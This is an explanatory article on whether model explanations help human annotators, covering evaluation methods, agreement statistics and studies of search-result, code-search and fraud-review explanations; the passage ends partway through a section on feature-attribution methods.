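# Do model explanations help human annotators? Inspected cases and human studies of ranked results

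## What ranked outputs, explanations and annotators are, and what counts as help

Many organisations use machine learning models to decide which items their staff should look at first. A model gives each item a score, software sorts the items by score, and a person works down the list. Developers often attach a short explanation to each item, hoping it will help the person judge it. Explainable AI is the research field that builds and tests such explanations. Researchers often claim that their explanations are useful to people, and their evidence ranges from a few well-chosen examples to controlled experiments.

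In an invented example, a moderator works for a newspaper's website where readers post 10,000 comments a day, about 300 of them abusive. The *base rate*, the share of items in the data that belong to the class the moderator is looking for, is therefore about 3%. A model scores each comment for how likely it is to be abusive, and the moderator sees a *ranked output*, the list of comments in order of score. In each comment, the software also highlights the phrase that raised the score most. This highlight is an *explanation*, which is anything a system shows with a model's output as a reason for it. The moderator is an *annotator*, a person who labels, verifies or corrects data. Crowd workers and professional analysts who do this work are annotators too. Marking the moderator's decisions right or wrong requires a *reference label* for each comment, the label that counts as correct. It might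 come from a senior editor, who can also make mistakes.

Suppose a developer reads the highlights in the first ten comments. Nine look sensible, but in the tenth the software has highlighted the commenter's user name. This check is a *case inspection*, and it is worthwhile because the tenth comment points to a possible fault that an average score could easily hide. But if the developer prints three of the nine good cases in a paper to show that highlights help moderators, those three are *anecdotal evidence*, meaning selected examples with no defined sample and no comparison. Nobody has yet observed moderators doing the job with and without highlights. A *human study* is an experiment in which people do a task under different conditions and researchers measure the results.

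### What annotators do

A moderator labels from scratch when they see only the comment and choose a label for it. In verification, the moderator sees the model's label and only has to say whether it is right. In correction, the moderator must also replace a wrong label with a better one. An explanation can direct attention to the relevant passage in any of these jobs, but in verification and correction it can also lead the moderator to accept a wrong label.

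Experiments do not always test the task annotators do. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) report in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* that studies rarely ask participants to accept or reject a prediction. Participants usually see the prediction and then give their own final answer. The team notes that accepting or rejecting might seem a step removed from real decisions. This is less of a concern for annotators, because they are often paid to check proposed labels.

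People also need little help with some tasks. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues give the example of judging sentiment in laptop reviews that average 15 words, which people can do confidently on their own. They examined 53 language datasets used in research on explanations and judged only 17 suitable for studying how people rely on a model. The rest mostly lacked a real application, had unrealistic inputs or were too easy.

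### Kinds of explanation

The simplest explanation is a piece of selected text. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, give the example of a question about the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. The system answers 900,000 square kilometres and shows two sentences from its source, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and the other giving the Kalahari's size. A reader can check the answer against the sentences in a few seconds.

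Other systems show weighted features, a list of words or data fields with a number for the importance of each. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several ways to calculate these numbers. One is to delete a word and measure how much the model's output changes. If a comment scores 0.91 with a certain insult and 0.40 without it, the insult gets a weight of 0.51. Another method, LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one for inputs close to a single case. Shapley methods average a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. These methods can give different weights for the same output.

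Written reasons are free text. In an example reproduced by Schuff and colleagues, a model's answer is that a man is touching a truck, and its written reason is that leaning over a pickup truck implies touching it. Chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer, can also serve as an explanation. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) sorts the explanations in 65 datasets slightly differently, into highlights, free text and structured explanations.

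Researchers disagree somewhat about what the word "explanation" should cover. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reserve it for a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people can understand. By that definition, a sentence that a separate program selects to accompany a search result might not qualify. A wider definition that includes such sentences suits the study of annotators better, because annotators usually cannot tell where a reason they are shown came from.

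### What counts as help

An explanation helps an annotator if it measurably increases accuracy or agreement, or measurably reduces time or over-reliance. Accuracy is how often the annotator's label matches the reference label, and agreement is how often annotators give the same label. Time is how long each item takes. *Over-reliance* is accepting the model's output when it is wrong. An explanation can improve one of these and make another worse.

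The improvement looks larger or smaller depending on what it is compared with. Suppose three groups of moderators label the same 100 comments as abusive or acceptable, and the model labels 80 of them correctly. The figures below are invented.

| What the moderators see | Correct labels | Model's wrong labels repeated | Time per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 70% | 30% | 40 seconds |
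| Comment, plus the model's label and score | 78% | 50% | 30 seconds |
| Comment, label and score, plus an explanation | 80% | 60% | 33 seconds |

A developer who compares the last row with the first can report a ten-point gain in accuracy, but eight of those points come from the label and score. The *incremental effect* of the explanation is the change it causes when added to what the moderators already see. Here, the explanation raises accuracy by two points, but moderators take three seconds longer per comment and repeat the model's mistakes more often. Whether it is worth adding depends on how much a missed or wrongly deleted comment harms the newspaper.

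The 30% in the first row comes from moderators who never saw the model's labels, so they made the same mistakes as the model independently. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues point out this confounder and describe a remedy from earlier work, in which researchers ask people for an answer before showing them the model's prediction, then count how often they keep a correct answer after seeing a wrong prediction.

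A fourth group could see a *placebo explanation*, such as a phrase that the software highlights at random. If that group also reached 80%, the content of the real highlights would be unlikely to explain the gain. Schuff and colleagues used this kind of control in a study of question-answering systems, pairing correct answers with randomly chosen facts.

Experiments with such comparisons have given mixed results. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues asked people to judge from photographs whether the fat in a meal exceeded a given percentage. Participants without any AI were right 46% of the time. Those who saw a simulated AI's recommendation reached 68%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 74%, an incremental effect of six points. The first two groups had only 18 and 19 people, although the team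 repeated the experiment and got the same main results. The simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored about 75%.

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues found no such gain on a harder task, verifying claims about non-disclosure agreements. Participants gave an initial answer, with the option of seeing the model's prediction and confidence, then saw an explanation and gave a final answer. Neither highlighted text nor influential training examples improved their decisions. The team recommends showing confidence in the baseline condition because it is easy to add and makes a stronger baseline than the prediction alone.

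People can like an explanation without being helped by it, so a satisfaction survey can lead to the wrong design. Buçinca and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation: a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised, and four photographs of meals that it treated as similar. Most participants (63%) preferred the AI that gave ingredient lists, and 65% trusted it more. Yet when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly only 48% of the time with the ingredient list, compared with 63% with the photographs. The question had two possible answers, so people who answered incorrectly in these cases had followed the AI's bad advice.

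Help also does not require *faithfulness*, which means that the explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon find the highlighted words more convincing, trust the right answers more, and do better at their task, even though the highlights don't show which words mattered to the model. Better performance by users is therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

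Conversely, a faithful explanation can look absurd. The user name that the newspaper's software highlighted may accurately show that the model has learned to penalise one commenter, or it may be an error in the highlighting method. Nauta and colleagues stress that people cannot tell which by looking at the explanation. An absurd but faithful highlight could be very useful to a moderator as a warning to ignore the score.

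### Agreement and Fleiss' kappa

Raw agreement is easy to inflate. If almost every comment is acceptable, moderators who label without reading will still agree most of the time. Researchers therefore usually correct for chance, often with Fleiss' kappa, which applies when every item receives the same number of labels:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of annotators who agree on an item, averaged over all items. Pₑ is the agreement expected if annotators assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as they actually used them. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

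Suppose three moderators label four comments. They all call the first abusive and the second acceptable. They split two to one for abusive on the third and two to one for acceptable on the fourth. Three moderators form three pairs, so the shares of agreeing pairs are 1, 1, 1/3 and 1/3, and their mean, P, is 0.667. Half of the twelve labels are "abusive", so Pₑ is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. Kappa is (0.667 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.33.

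Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare. Suppose the same three moderators label ten comments. They all call eight acceptable, and for each of the other two, one moderator chooses "abusive" and two choose "acceptable". P is then 0.867, but because only 2 of the 30 labels are "abusive", Pₑ is 0.876 and kappa is −0.07, slightly worse than chance. Published scales describe ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate", but those cut-offs are based on opinion, and the number of categories also affects kappa.

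A high kappa does not show that the labels are accurate. An explanation that gives every moderator the same misleading hint can make them agree more while labeling less accurately.

### Three levels of evaluation

Human studies differ in how closely they resemble the annotator's work, and many evaluations involve no people. Researchers still classify evaluations using the scheme that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*.

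Doshi-Velez and Kim call the level furthest from the job functionally grounded. At this level, a computer calculates a stand-in for quality, such as the number of words in an explanation or whether the model's output changes when the highlighted words are deleted. These measures are inexpensive, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or explanation in question. They also accept such measures for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. However, a stand-in may not reflect what people need. In a study of ten question-answering systems, Schuff and colleagues found that automatic scores correlated poorly with human ratings of quality.

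Human-grounded evaluation asks people to do a simplified task. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and explanation, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Lay participants can do these tasks, which keeps costs down and allows larger samples. Buçinca and colleagues showed that this kind of evaluation can mislead. When participants had to predict the AI's decision about each meal, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar photographs to the one that listed ingredients. When other participants had to judge the meals themselves, more preferred the AI that listed ingredients. The team suggests that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but can skip it when they have a real decision to make.

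Application-grounded evaluation tests the intended users, such as doctors making diagnoses or moderators clearing a queue, on the real task or a shortened version of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success in such a test as strong evidence because it directly measures how well the system serves its purpose. They add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people would help.

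Case inspection is none of these. Nauta and colleagues describe sensible-looking examples as passing a first test, face validity, and cite a case where this test fails badly. Highlighted regions in images can look very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the model. An observer who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the model answered "bird" concludes that the highlight explains the answer.

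### How common each kind of evidence is

Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% included quantitative tests and 22% included a user study. Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts, or roughly one in twenty of all the papers. The share relying only on anecdotes fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Evaluation was less common in older work. Nauta and colleagues report that only 21% of the 190 techniques and tools reviewed in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) had any evaluation beyond toy examples.

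A newer count suggests little improvement. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 papers from the 2023 to 2025 editions of three machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed a user study. In smaller samples from a computer vision conference and a language processing conference in 2025, 19% and 20% of papers had user studies. The 11% is weak evidence of a decline since 2020, because the two reviews covered different conferences and selected papers differently. The newer review also used a language model to code the papers. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but those 25 answers covered twenty different questions.

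Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and confirmed a human study in 128 of them, or 0.7%. Their title, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, claims more than their method can support. They read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and treated all the others as having no human study. Their search terms did not include "user study", which is probably the most common name for this kind of research. The true share is therefore at least 0.7% and could be many times higher. Of the 237 relevant papers they read, 54% included a human study.

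Suh and colleagues report that thirteen of those 128 papers did not give the number of participants. Some relied on two or three domain experts, and many recruited college students to stand in for specialists. Many only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, so they did not measure any change in the participants' work.

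Quantitative studies can have this problem too. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) classes 41 studies as purely quantitative, 31 as mixed and 10 as purely qualitative, and its example of a quantitative method is a questionnaire with rating scales. Practitioners' own reports have the same weakness. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. About three quarters thought the explanations had helped significantly or moderately, and 12% had run a user study to check whether the explanations were correct.

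## Search results with a sentence or label explaining each one

To compare search methods, researchers need to know which documents are relevant to which queries, so they pay annotators called relevance assessors to read documents and decide. An explanation beside each document might make this work faster or more accurate, but the usual evidence for that is thin. Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022) surveyed methods for explaining search systems in *Explainable Information Retrieval* and noted that a surprising number of papers claim interpretability after only simple anecdotal experiments. Avishek Anand, the survey's first author, had already co-written a paper that includes anecdotal examples, a human study and a test with a planted fault, which makes it useful for comparing them.

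### How Select-And-Rank works

Most explanations of search results come from a separate method that analyses the ranking model afterwards, and such a method can misrepresent how the model reached its score. *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking* (Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand, 2021) describes a system, Select-And-Rank, that first picks some sentences from a document, then scores the document on those sentences alone and uses them as the explanation.

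One component, the selector, gives each sentence *i* a score *w*ᵢ for its relevance to the query. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

Three sentences with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranker, a version of the language model BERT, then takes the *k* highest-scoring sentences in their original order and produces one relevance score for the document. In the main ranking experiments *k* was 20, because 20 sentences roughly fill BERT's input limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

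The training data recorded which documents were relevant but not which sentences made them relevant, so the selector had to learn from the ranker's errors. Training works by small adjustments, but a small change in one sentence's score usually leaves the top 20 sentences the same, which provides no information about how to adjust the scores. During training, the team added random noise to the scores so that different sentences would be selected, and used a smooth approximation of the selection to calculate the adjustments. The finished system selects the 20 sentences with the highest scores.

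Select-And-Rank, which reads only selected sentences, ranked documents about as well as a BERT ranker that read the beginning of each document. On TREC-DL, a standard collection of web documents with human relevance judgements, Select-And-Rank scored 0.597 on nDCG and the BERT ranker scored 0.581. nDCG ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. Select-And-Rank was slightly behind on two other collections.

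The ranker cannot have used any sentence outside the 20 it received, which is a stronger guarantee than most explanations provide. But Leonhardt and colleagues acknowledge that it may have used only a few of them.

### The hunting bow

Under the heading "Anecdotal Examples", Leonhardt and colleagues print two rankings for the query "how long to hold bow in yoga", with the top-scoring sentence from each document. The first ranking starts with relevant sentences such as "How long do I hold yoga poses?", but the sentence at rank 5 is about pulling a hunting bow to build strength before releasing the arrow. They conclude that the model treated "bow" as the weapon rather than the yoga pose.

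Case inspection works well here because the sentence reveals a mistake that a relevance score would not have, and it suggests a cause that a developer can test. If the query asked about cobra pose instead, the hunting document should drop out of the results. The second ranking, from a variant that picks sentences by comparing word meanings, adds some support because it puts the same hunting document in fifth place.

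The diagnosis is likely but not certain. The table shows one sentence per document, while the ranker could use up to 20, so another passage in the hunting article may have mattered more. Anyone who reads enough rankings will also find a telling example, and a single query cannot show how often the model confuses two senses of a word.

The example also doesn't show that assessors would do better work. An assessor who saw the hunting sentence could probably reject the document immediately, but perhaps they could do so just as quickly from its title or first paragraph. The sensible-looking sentences may be less useful than the hunting one. "How long do I hold yoga poses?" repeats the query without answering it, so an assessor still has to read on to decide whether the document contains the answer.

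In another printed example, the selector causes a ranking error. The query is a false claim to be checked, that a commodore ranks above a rear admiral, and two encyclopedia articles each contain a sentence that refutes it. The selector passed that sentence to the ranker for the article on commodores, which came third, but not for the article on rear admirals, which came 23rd. One of the five selected "sentences" is also just a fragment, "In some European navies (e.g.", apparently because the program that divides the text treats the full stop in an abbreviation as the end of a sentence.

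### What the human study tested

Leonhardt and colleagues also ran an experiment with people. They randomly chose 30 queries from TREC-DL and, for each, one document that the official assessors had judged relevant and one they had judged irrelevant. They prepared four versions of each document, making 240 items: the full text, and extracts of the 5, 10 or 15 sentences that the selector scored highest. Eighty participants from the recruitment platform Prolific judged 12 items each, for a total of 960 judgements, and nobody judged the same document twice for a query. Participants said whether the text contained information that helped to answer the query, and whether they had used their browser's search function. The software recorded how long they took.

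People took more time and used browser search more often when texts were longer. Accuracy was roughly the same across lengths but highest with 15 sentences. The researchers suspect that people given full documents searched for matching words instead of reading. They conclude that the extracts are faithful explanations that let people judge documents faster.

The time saving is credible, since short texts take less time to read. It also fits earlier crowdsourcing research, cited in *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025), in which summaries made assessors more efficient with little loss of accuracy. The comparison is apt because Leonhardt and colleagues also tested summaries, showing participants the selected sentences in place of the document. The study therefore measures whether an extract contains enough to support the same decision. It does not measure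 the effect of adding an explanation, because no participant saw the model's score or a full document with the selected sentences highlighted.

The study also leaves open whether the choice of sentences mattered. The team tried random sentences only on the ranker, which then scored an nDCG of 0.492. People might have done better with them than the ranker did. The team infers from its ranking results that documents repeat relevant information in several places. If so, 15 random sentences, or the first 15, might have served participants almost as well. Showing participants a random extract as a placebo explanation would have tested this.

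"Roughly level" accuracy could hide a real loss. Each version received about 240 judgements, so if accuracy was near 80%, the difference between two versions has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The margin is larger after accounting for each participant having made 12 of the judgements. Half the documents were also irrelevant, and an extract from an irrelevant document lacks the answer just as the full text does. Any harm from shortening would therefore fall mostly on judgements of the relevant documents, and a single accuracy figure for all documents understates it.

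In this study, the team uses "faithful" to describe how well the sentences represent the document. Participants' accuracy is evidence of that, but not of how well the sentences represent the model's reasoning.

### A planted fault

In the paper's strongest use of inspection, Leonhardt and colleagues created a fault themselves. They added the sentence "THIS IS A BUG" to the start of every relevant document in the training and test data, but not to irrelevant ones. A model trained on this collection can ignore the query and look for the sentence.

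The spoiled model scored very well on the usual measures, with an nDCG of 0.66 and a relevant document ranked first for every query. A developer who looked only at these scores would have had no reason to suspect a fault. The explanations showed the fault, because the selector ranked the planted sentence first in nearly every document.

With the yoga query, the reader infers the model's mistake from the explanation and then credits the explanation with revealing it, without an independent check. Here the team knew the right answer beforehand, so the explanations could have failed the test. The team also counted results over the whole test set instead of choosing one result.

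The test was easy, however, because most faults are less obvious than text in capital letters. A real leak might be a date format or a standard page footer, which a reader could dismiss as clutter. The team also counted how often the planted sentence appeared in the selection, not how often a person noticed it.

Sorting a whole batch of failures is more informative than inspecting a single case, because a developer can then tell what to repair first. In *XSearch*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 93 failures of a system that finds program code from a written description. In 32% of them, the description included a requirement that the correct code did not implement. In another 12%, the system had missed part of the description.

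### GenEx and the Wikipedia headings

*Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (Rahimi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduces GenEx, a model that explains a search result with a label of a few words instead of a sentence from the document. The label describes the aspect of the query that the document covers. If someone searches for "Obamacare" and gets a page about an additional tax on income, a good label would be "impacts on medicare tax".

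Before building the model, the researchers tested whether such labels could help people. They made artificial search results from 36 Wikipedia articles, using each article's title as the query, its sections as the documents, and the section headings as the explanations. This produced 240 pairs of a query and an aspect. For each pair, workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk read a description of the information wanted and chose among five sections of the article, only one of which was right. Some workers saw only snippets, the short extracts that search engines display, while others saw the same snippets with the headings beside them. The 51 workers gave 1,440 accepted judgements, three per pair in each condition.

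| | Snippet only | Snippet and heading |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 66% | 91% |
| Pairs on which most workers were right | 168 of 240 | 224 of 240 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.67 | 0.92 |

These effects are large, and the design suits the question better than the one used for Select-And-Rank. The heading was added to what people already saw, so the difference between the columns is its incremental effect.

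Rahimi and colleagues report two different time savings. In the text, the average time to find the right section falls from 32.4 to 25.4 seconds, or 22%. In their results table, it falls from 35.7 to 23.1 seconds, or 35%. The larger saving is a macro-average, calculated by averaging times within each pair and then across pairs so that every pair counts equally. Both savings count only correct answers. The researchers also describe limiting the time comparison to the 167 pairs on which most workers were right in both conditions, but it is unclear whether this applies to both figures. The 22% figure is safer to quote and appears in the paper's introduction.

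The main reservation is that workers could get the answer right by comparing the description with the labels, without considering the documents. Rahimi and colleagues wrote the descriptions to explain the aspects, which were the section headings. For example, a description might ask for information about a city's public transport when one of the five results has the label "Transport". Each label is also certain to be correct, because a Wikipedia editor wrote it for its section.

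Choosing one result from five also helps, because workers could eliminate four and take the one left. An assessor working down a real ranking has to decide on each document, since several or none may be relevant.

The team also rejected any set of four queries in which a worker made more than two mistakes, unless the worker gave a good reason for thinking that no result was relevant. This rule raised the reported accuracy, but it probably did not create the gap. A worker with a 60% chance of getting each query right would fail about 18% of sets, and the sets that passed would show 68% accuracy. A worker with a 90% chance would lose almost no sets. The filter therefore raises accuracy more in the snippet-only condition. Its main drawback is that it requires the right answers, which a project paying for labels does not have.

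Rahimi and colleagues point out that they made the search results by hand. They write in their abstract that adding GenEx explanations "greatly impacts user satisfaction and search performance", but GenEx produced none of the explanations in this experiment.

### QED and the checking of answers

In *QED*, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) also used hand-made explanations, in a larger study of verification. They showed people a question, a Wikipedia passage and a highlighted answer, and asked whether the answer was right. A QED explanation marks the sentence that is supposed to contain the answer and links the phrases in the question and the sentence that refer to the same thing. For the question "who wrote the film howl's moving castle", it links "the film howl's moving castle" to the title in a sentence saying that Hayao Miyazaki wrote and directed it. The reader then only has to check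 whether writing and directing a film implies writing it.

In the study, 354 raters made 14,115 judgements on 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. One group saw the highlighted answer, another also saw the supporting sentence highlighted, and the last saw the linked phrases as well. The team told all the raters that the system was wrong about half the time.

| What raters saw | Judged correctly overall | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers rejected |
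|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 67.5% | 90.4% | about 45% |
| Answer and sentence | 69.7% | 92.4% | 47.1% |
| Answer, sentence and linked phrases | 70.2% | 90.6% | 49.7% |

The full explanation helped raters reject about five percentage points more of the incorrect answers, though they still accepted half of them. The improvement remained in a statistical model that accounts for differences in rater skill and question difficulty. Highlighting the sentence alone accounted for most of the overall gain, and the linked phrases added only half a point.

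For correct answers, the same statistical model showed a significant drop in accuracy with the full explanation, as large on its scale as the improvement on incorrect answers. The raw percentages do not show this drop between the first and last groups, but they do show one between the second group and the last, from 92.4% to 90.6%. Lamm and colleagues observe that raters became less inclined to accept answers as the highlighting grew more complicated, which would improve accuracy on incorrect answers and reduce it on correct ones.

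Whether the linked phrases help depends on how often the system is wrong. In the study it was wrong half the time, which favours an explanation that makes people more sceptical. If only 10% of the answers were wrong and raters behaved as they did in the table, those who saw the answer and sentence would be right 87.9% of the time, and those who also saw the linked phrases 86.5%. The linked phrases would improve accuracy only if more than about 41% of the answers were wrong. The differences behind this calculation are small and uncertain, but it shows how an explanation that helped in an experiment could make raters less accurate in practice.

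### From ideal explanations to model-made ones

The GenEx and QED experiments both tested ideal explanations. Testing these early is useful because there is little point in training a model to imitate them if they do not help. A positive result shows how much a model's explanations could help if they were equally good.

Lamm and colleagues trained a model to produce the links in QED explanations when it already had the correct answer. Of the links it produced, 68% matched those of the human annotators, and it found 61% of the annotators' links. On a combined measure of these two rates, the model scored 65, while pairs of human annotators scored 84 when compared with each other. Raters who saw the model's explanations would therefore have seen many doubtful links. The problem might be worse for incorrect answers, because a model could invent a link that hides the faulty step, which a careful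 person's explanation can expose.

GenEx's designers trained it on 6.4 million Wikipedia sections, with the headings as the target. They then measured the word overlap between its labels and reference labels on a scale from 0 to 1. GenEx scored 0.36 on new Wikipedia sections and 0.06 on one set of general web pages, while the headings in the experiment with workers would have scored 1. A good label can use different words from the reference, and the references for web pages were rough, so 0.06 does not mean that the labels were useless.

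Rahimi and colleagues then asked people about GenEx's own labels, with three workers judging each of 75 query-document pairs. Most workers preferred GenEx to TextRank, a keyword method, for 73% of the pairs and preferred TextRank for 20%. Most preferred GenEx to LIME, which imitates a model with a simpler one, for 50% of the pairs and preferred LIME for 32%. On a scale where 3 meant "acceptable" and 5 "very good", the labels averaged 4.06 for grammar, 3.23 for relevance to the query and 3.07 for relevance to the document.

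The team presents this as a check on whether the generated labels help people in the way the first study suggested, but the workers only gave opinions and did not search for anything. The team did not repeat the five-result task with GenEx's labels in place of the headings, which would have been simple and would have answered the question. The team also designed GenEx for relevant documents and left irrelevant ones to future work. An assessor's list contains many irrelevant documents, and a plausible label on one could lead the assessor to accept it as relevant.

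Inspection again revealed a fault. For the query "OCD", GenEx labelled a page about obsessive-compulsive disorder "obsessive", which tells the searcher nothing new. Rahimi and colleagues found that GenEx avoids repeating the exact words of the query but does not match an abbreviation to the words it stands for. They therefore expect abbreviations in general to cause problems, which a developer could check by testing a list of them.

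Newer language models may have narrowed the gap. *Generating Search Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) reports GenEx-style labels that are consistently more accurate and plausible than those of a range of earlier models. But *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) found that the passages language models mark as useful in relevant documents often differ from those that people mark. Neither result shows whether annotators would work better with the explanations, since a passage that a person would not have chosen might still help them decide.

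### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies showed people explanations of ranked or recommended items, but most did not measure the effect on a task. *LLM as Explainable Re-Ranker for Recommendation System* (2025) had five participants rate the clarity and persuasiveness of reasons for film rankings. Persuasiveness may be undesirable in explanations for annotators, because a persuasive reason for a bad ranking makes them more likely to accept it.

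In *CREST*, Javdan, Krishnamoorthy and Baysal (2025) tested a system that helps engineers at the telecommunications company Ericsson find old fault reports that resemble a new one. It shows separate relevance scores for aspects such as the fault's impact and how often it occurs. Three of the intended users looked at the top five results for each of five real reports. They rated the explanation of the scores "good" in 8 of 15 cases and "fair" in 6. For one report, their ratings of the ranking's accuracy were "excellent", "fair" and "very poor". Nobody used the system without the separate scores, so the ratings don't measure what those scores contributed. Javdan and colleagues rightly call the study exploratory.

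In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants saw two answers that a system had composed from search results, one good and one deficient, and said which they trusted more, first without explanations and then with them. Every explanation was truthful by design, including about an answer's shortcomings, so this is another test of ideal explanations, specifically their effect on trust. In the related field of group recommendations, *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) found no significant difference in understanding between people who saw explanations and those who did not.

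Liu and colleagues ran the most relevant recent experiment, because it used a model's own explanations and measured performance. The model, XSearch, divides a query into parts and matches each part to lines of code. The 20 participants had 20 tasks, each with a description and five pieces of Python code, only one of which did what the description asked. The other four were wrong results that another search model had ranked highly, so they looked plausible. Ten participants saw only the code, and the other ten also saw XSearch's matches highlighted.

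Accuracy was 69.5% without the highlighting and 80.0% with it. The average time for the whole session fell 38%, from 2,863 to 1,775 seconds. Both differences were statistically significant. In interviews, participants without highlighting said they had often chosen code because it contained words from the description. In one task, the correct code had to merge two dictionaries (tables of keys and values) and overwrite existing keys. A wrong candidate merged them but did not overwrite, which is easy to miss without highlighting.

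This is better evidence for real explanations than anything in the GenEx or QED papers, but it does not isolate what the explanations add. If one candidate has lines that match every part of the query, the highlighting also reveals which candidate the model ranks highest, and some of the gain may come from that implicit recommendation. A group that saw XSearch's top-ranked candidate without highlighting would have separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the explanation. Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that the comparison group had similarity scores, but in describing the study they mention only code. They also do not report separate results for tasks on which XSearch's matches were wrong, so they do not measure over-reliance. The tasks came from CodeSearchNet, which they had also used to train XSearch, and XSearch's explanations may be less reliable on unfamiliar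 code.

Liu and colleagues describe ten matched pairs of participants, with one member of each pair in each group, but their averages for novices, intermediate programmers and experts add up to the overall results only if the groups had different mixtures of experience. The group without highlighting must have had six novices, one intermediate programmer and three experts, and the group with highlighting four, one and five. Giving the second group the same mixture as the first would reduce the accuracy gain only from 10.5 to 9.4 points and the time saving from 38% to 34%, so the imbalance accounts for only a small part of either gain. Novices, who may be the closest match for crowd workers, became faster but hardly more accurate, going from 75% to 76%. The paper's most striking figure, a rise from 45% to 85% among intermediate programmers, compares just one person with another, though the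 team describes it as a levelling-up effect.

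## Fraud analysts reviewing risky payments: two studies that disagree

Most of the search experiments used crowd workers instead of the assessors who would do the job. Two studies of payment fraud used the same three professional analysts, real payments and the model already in use at a large online retailer. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) reported that the analysts were most accurate without the model's score. Seeing the score made them less accurate, and adding explanations recovered part of the loss. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) changed the experiment to resemble the analysts' work more closely. They found that the score made analysts faster and more accurate, and that explanations only slowed them down.

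### How a payment reaches an analyst

The retailer's model gives each payment a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. Software automatically approves payments that score below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review the payments in between, along with some others that the retailer's own rules flag. Of the 231,362 payments that Amarasinghe and colleagues drew on, the software approved 82.1% and declined 3.2%.

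The analysts therefore get the payments the model is least certain about, and about 15% of these are fraudulent. Their scores are close together, so the scores do little to distinguish them. An explanation could in principle do more, because two payments can have the same score for different reasons.

For each payment, the analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items bought, the customer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who does more research or contacts the customer. Escalation usually leads to the right decision but takes much longer.

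### Where the six features come from

Both teams tested three feature-attribution methods, which divide a model's output among its input fields. The retailer's model is a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts payments by applying a series of tests to their data.

An invented tree with two questions shows how the methods differ. Half of all payments come from new cards, and half of the payments in each group have mismatched addresses. The tree gives a payment with both warning signs an 80% chance of fraud and every other payment a 0% chance, so the average prediction is 20%. A payment with both signs is 60 points above the average, and a feature-attribution method divides those 60 points between the new card and the mismatched addresses.

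TreeInterpreter follows the payment's path through the tree. If the tree checks the card first, the average chance of fraud rises from 20% to 40% at that step, so the new card gets 20 points. Checking the addresses then raises it to 80%, so the mismatch gets 40. A tree that made the same checks in the opposite order would make identical predictions, but TreeInterpreter would swap the two weights.

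TreeSHAP uses Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could become known. The new card adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its average is 30. The mismatch also averages 30. A real model with over a hundred features has too many orders to try one at a time, but TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate the exact average quickly.

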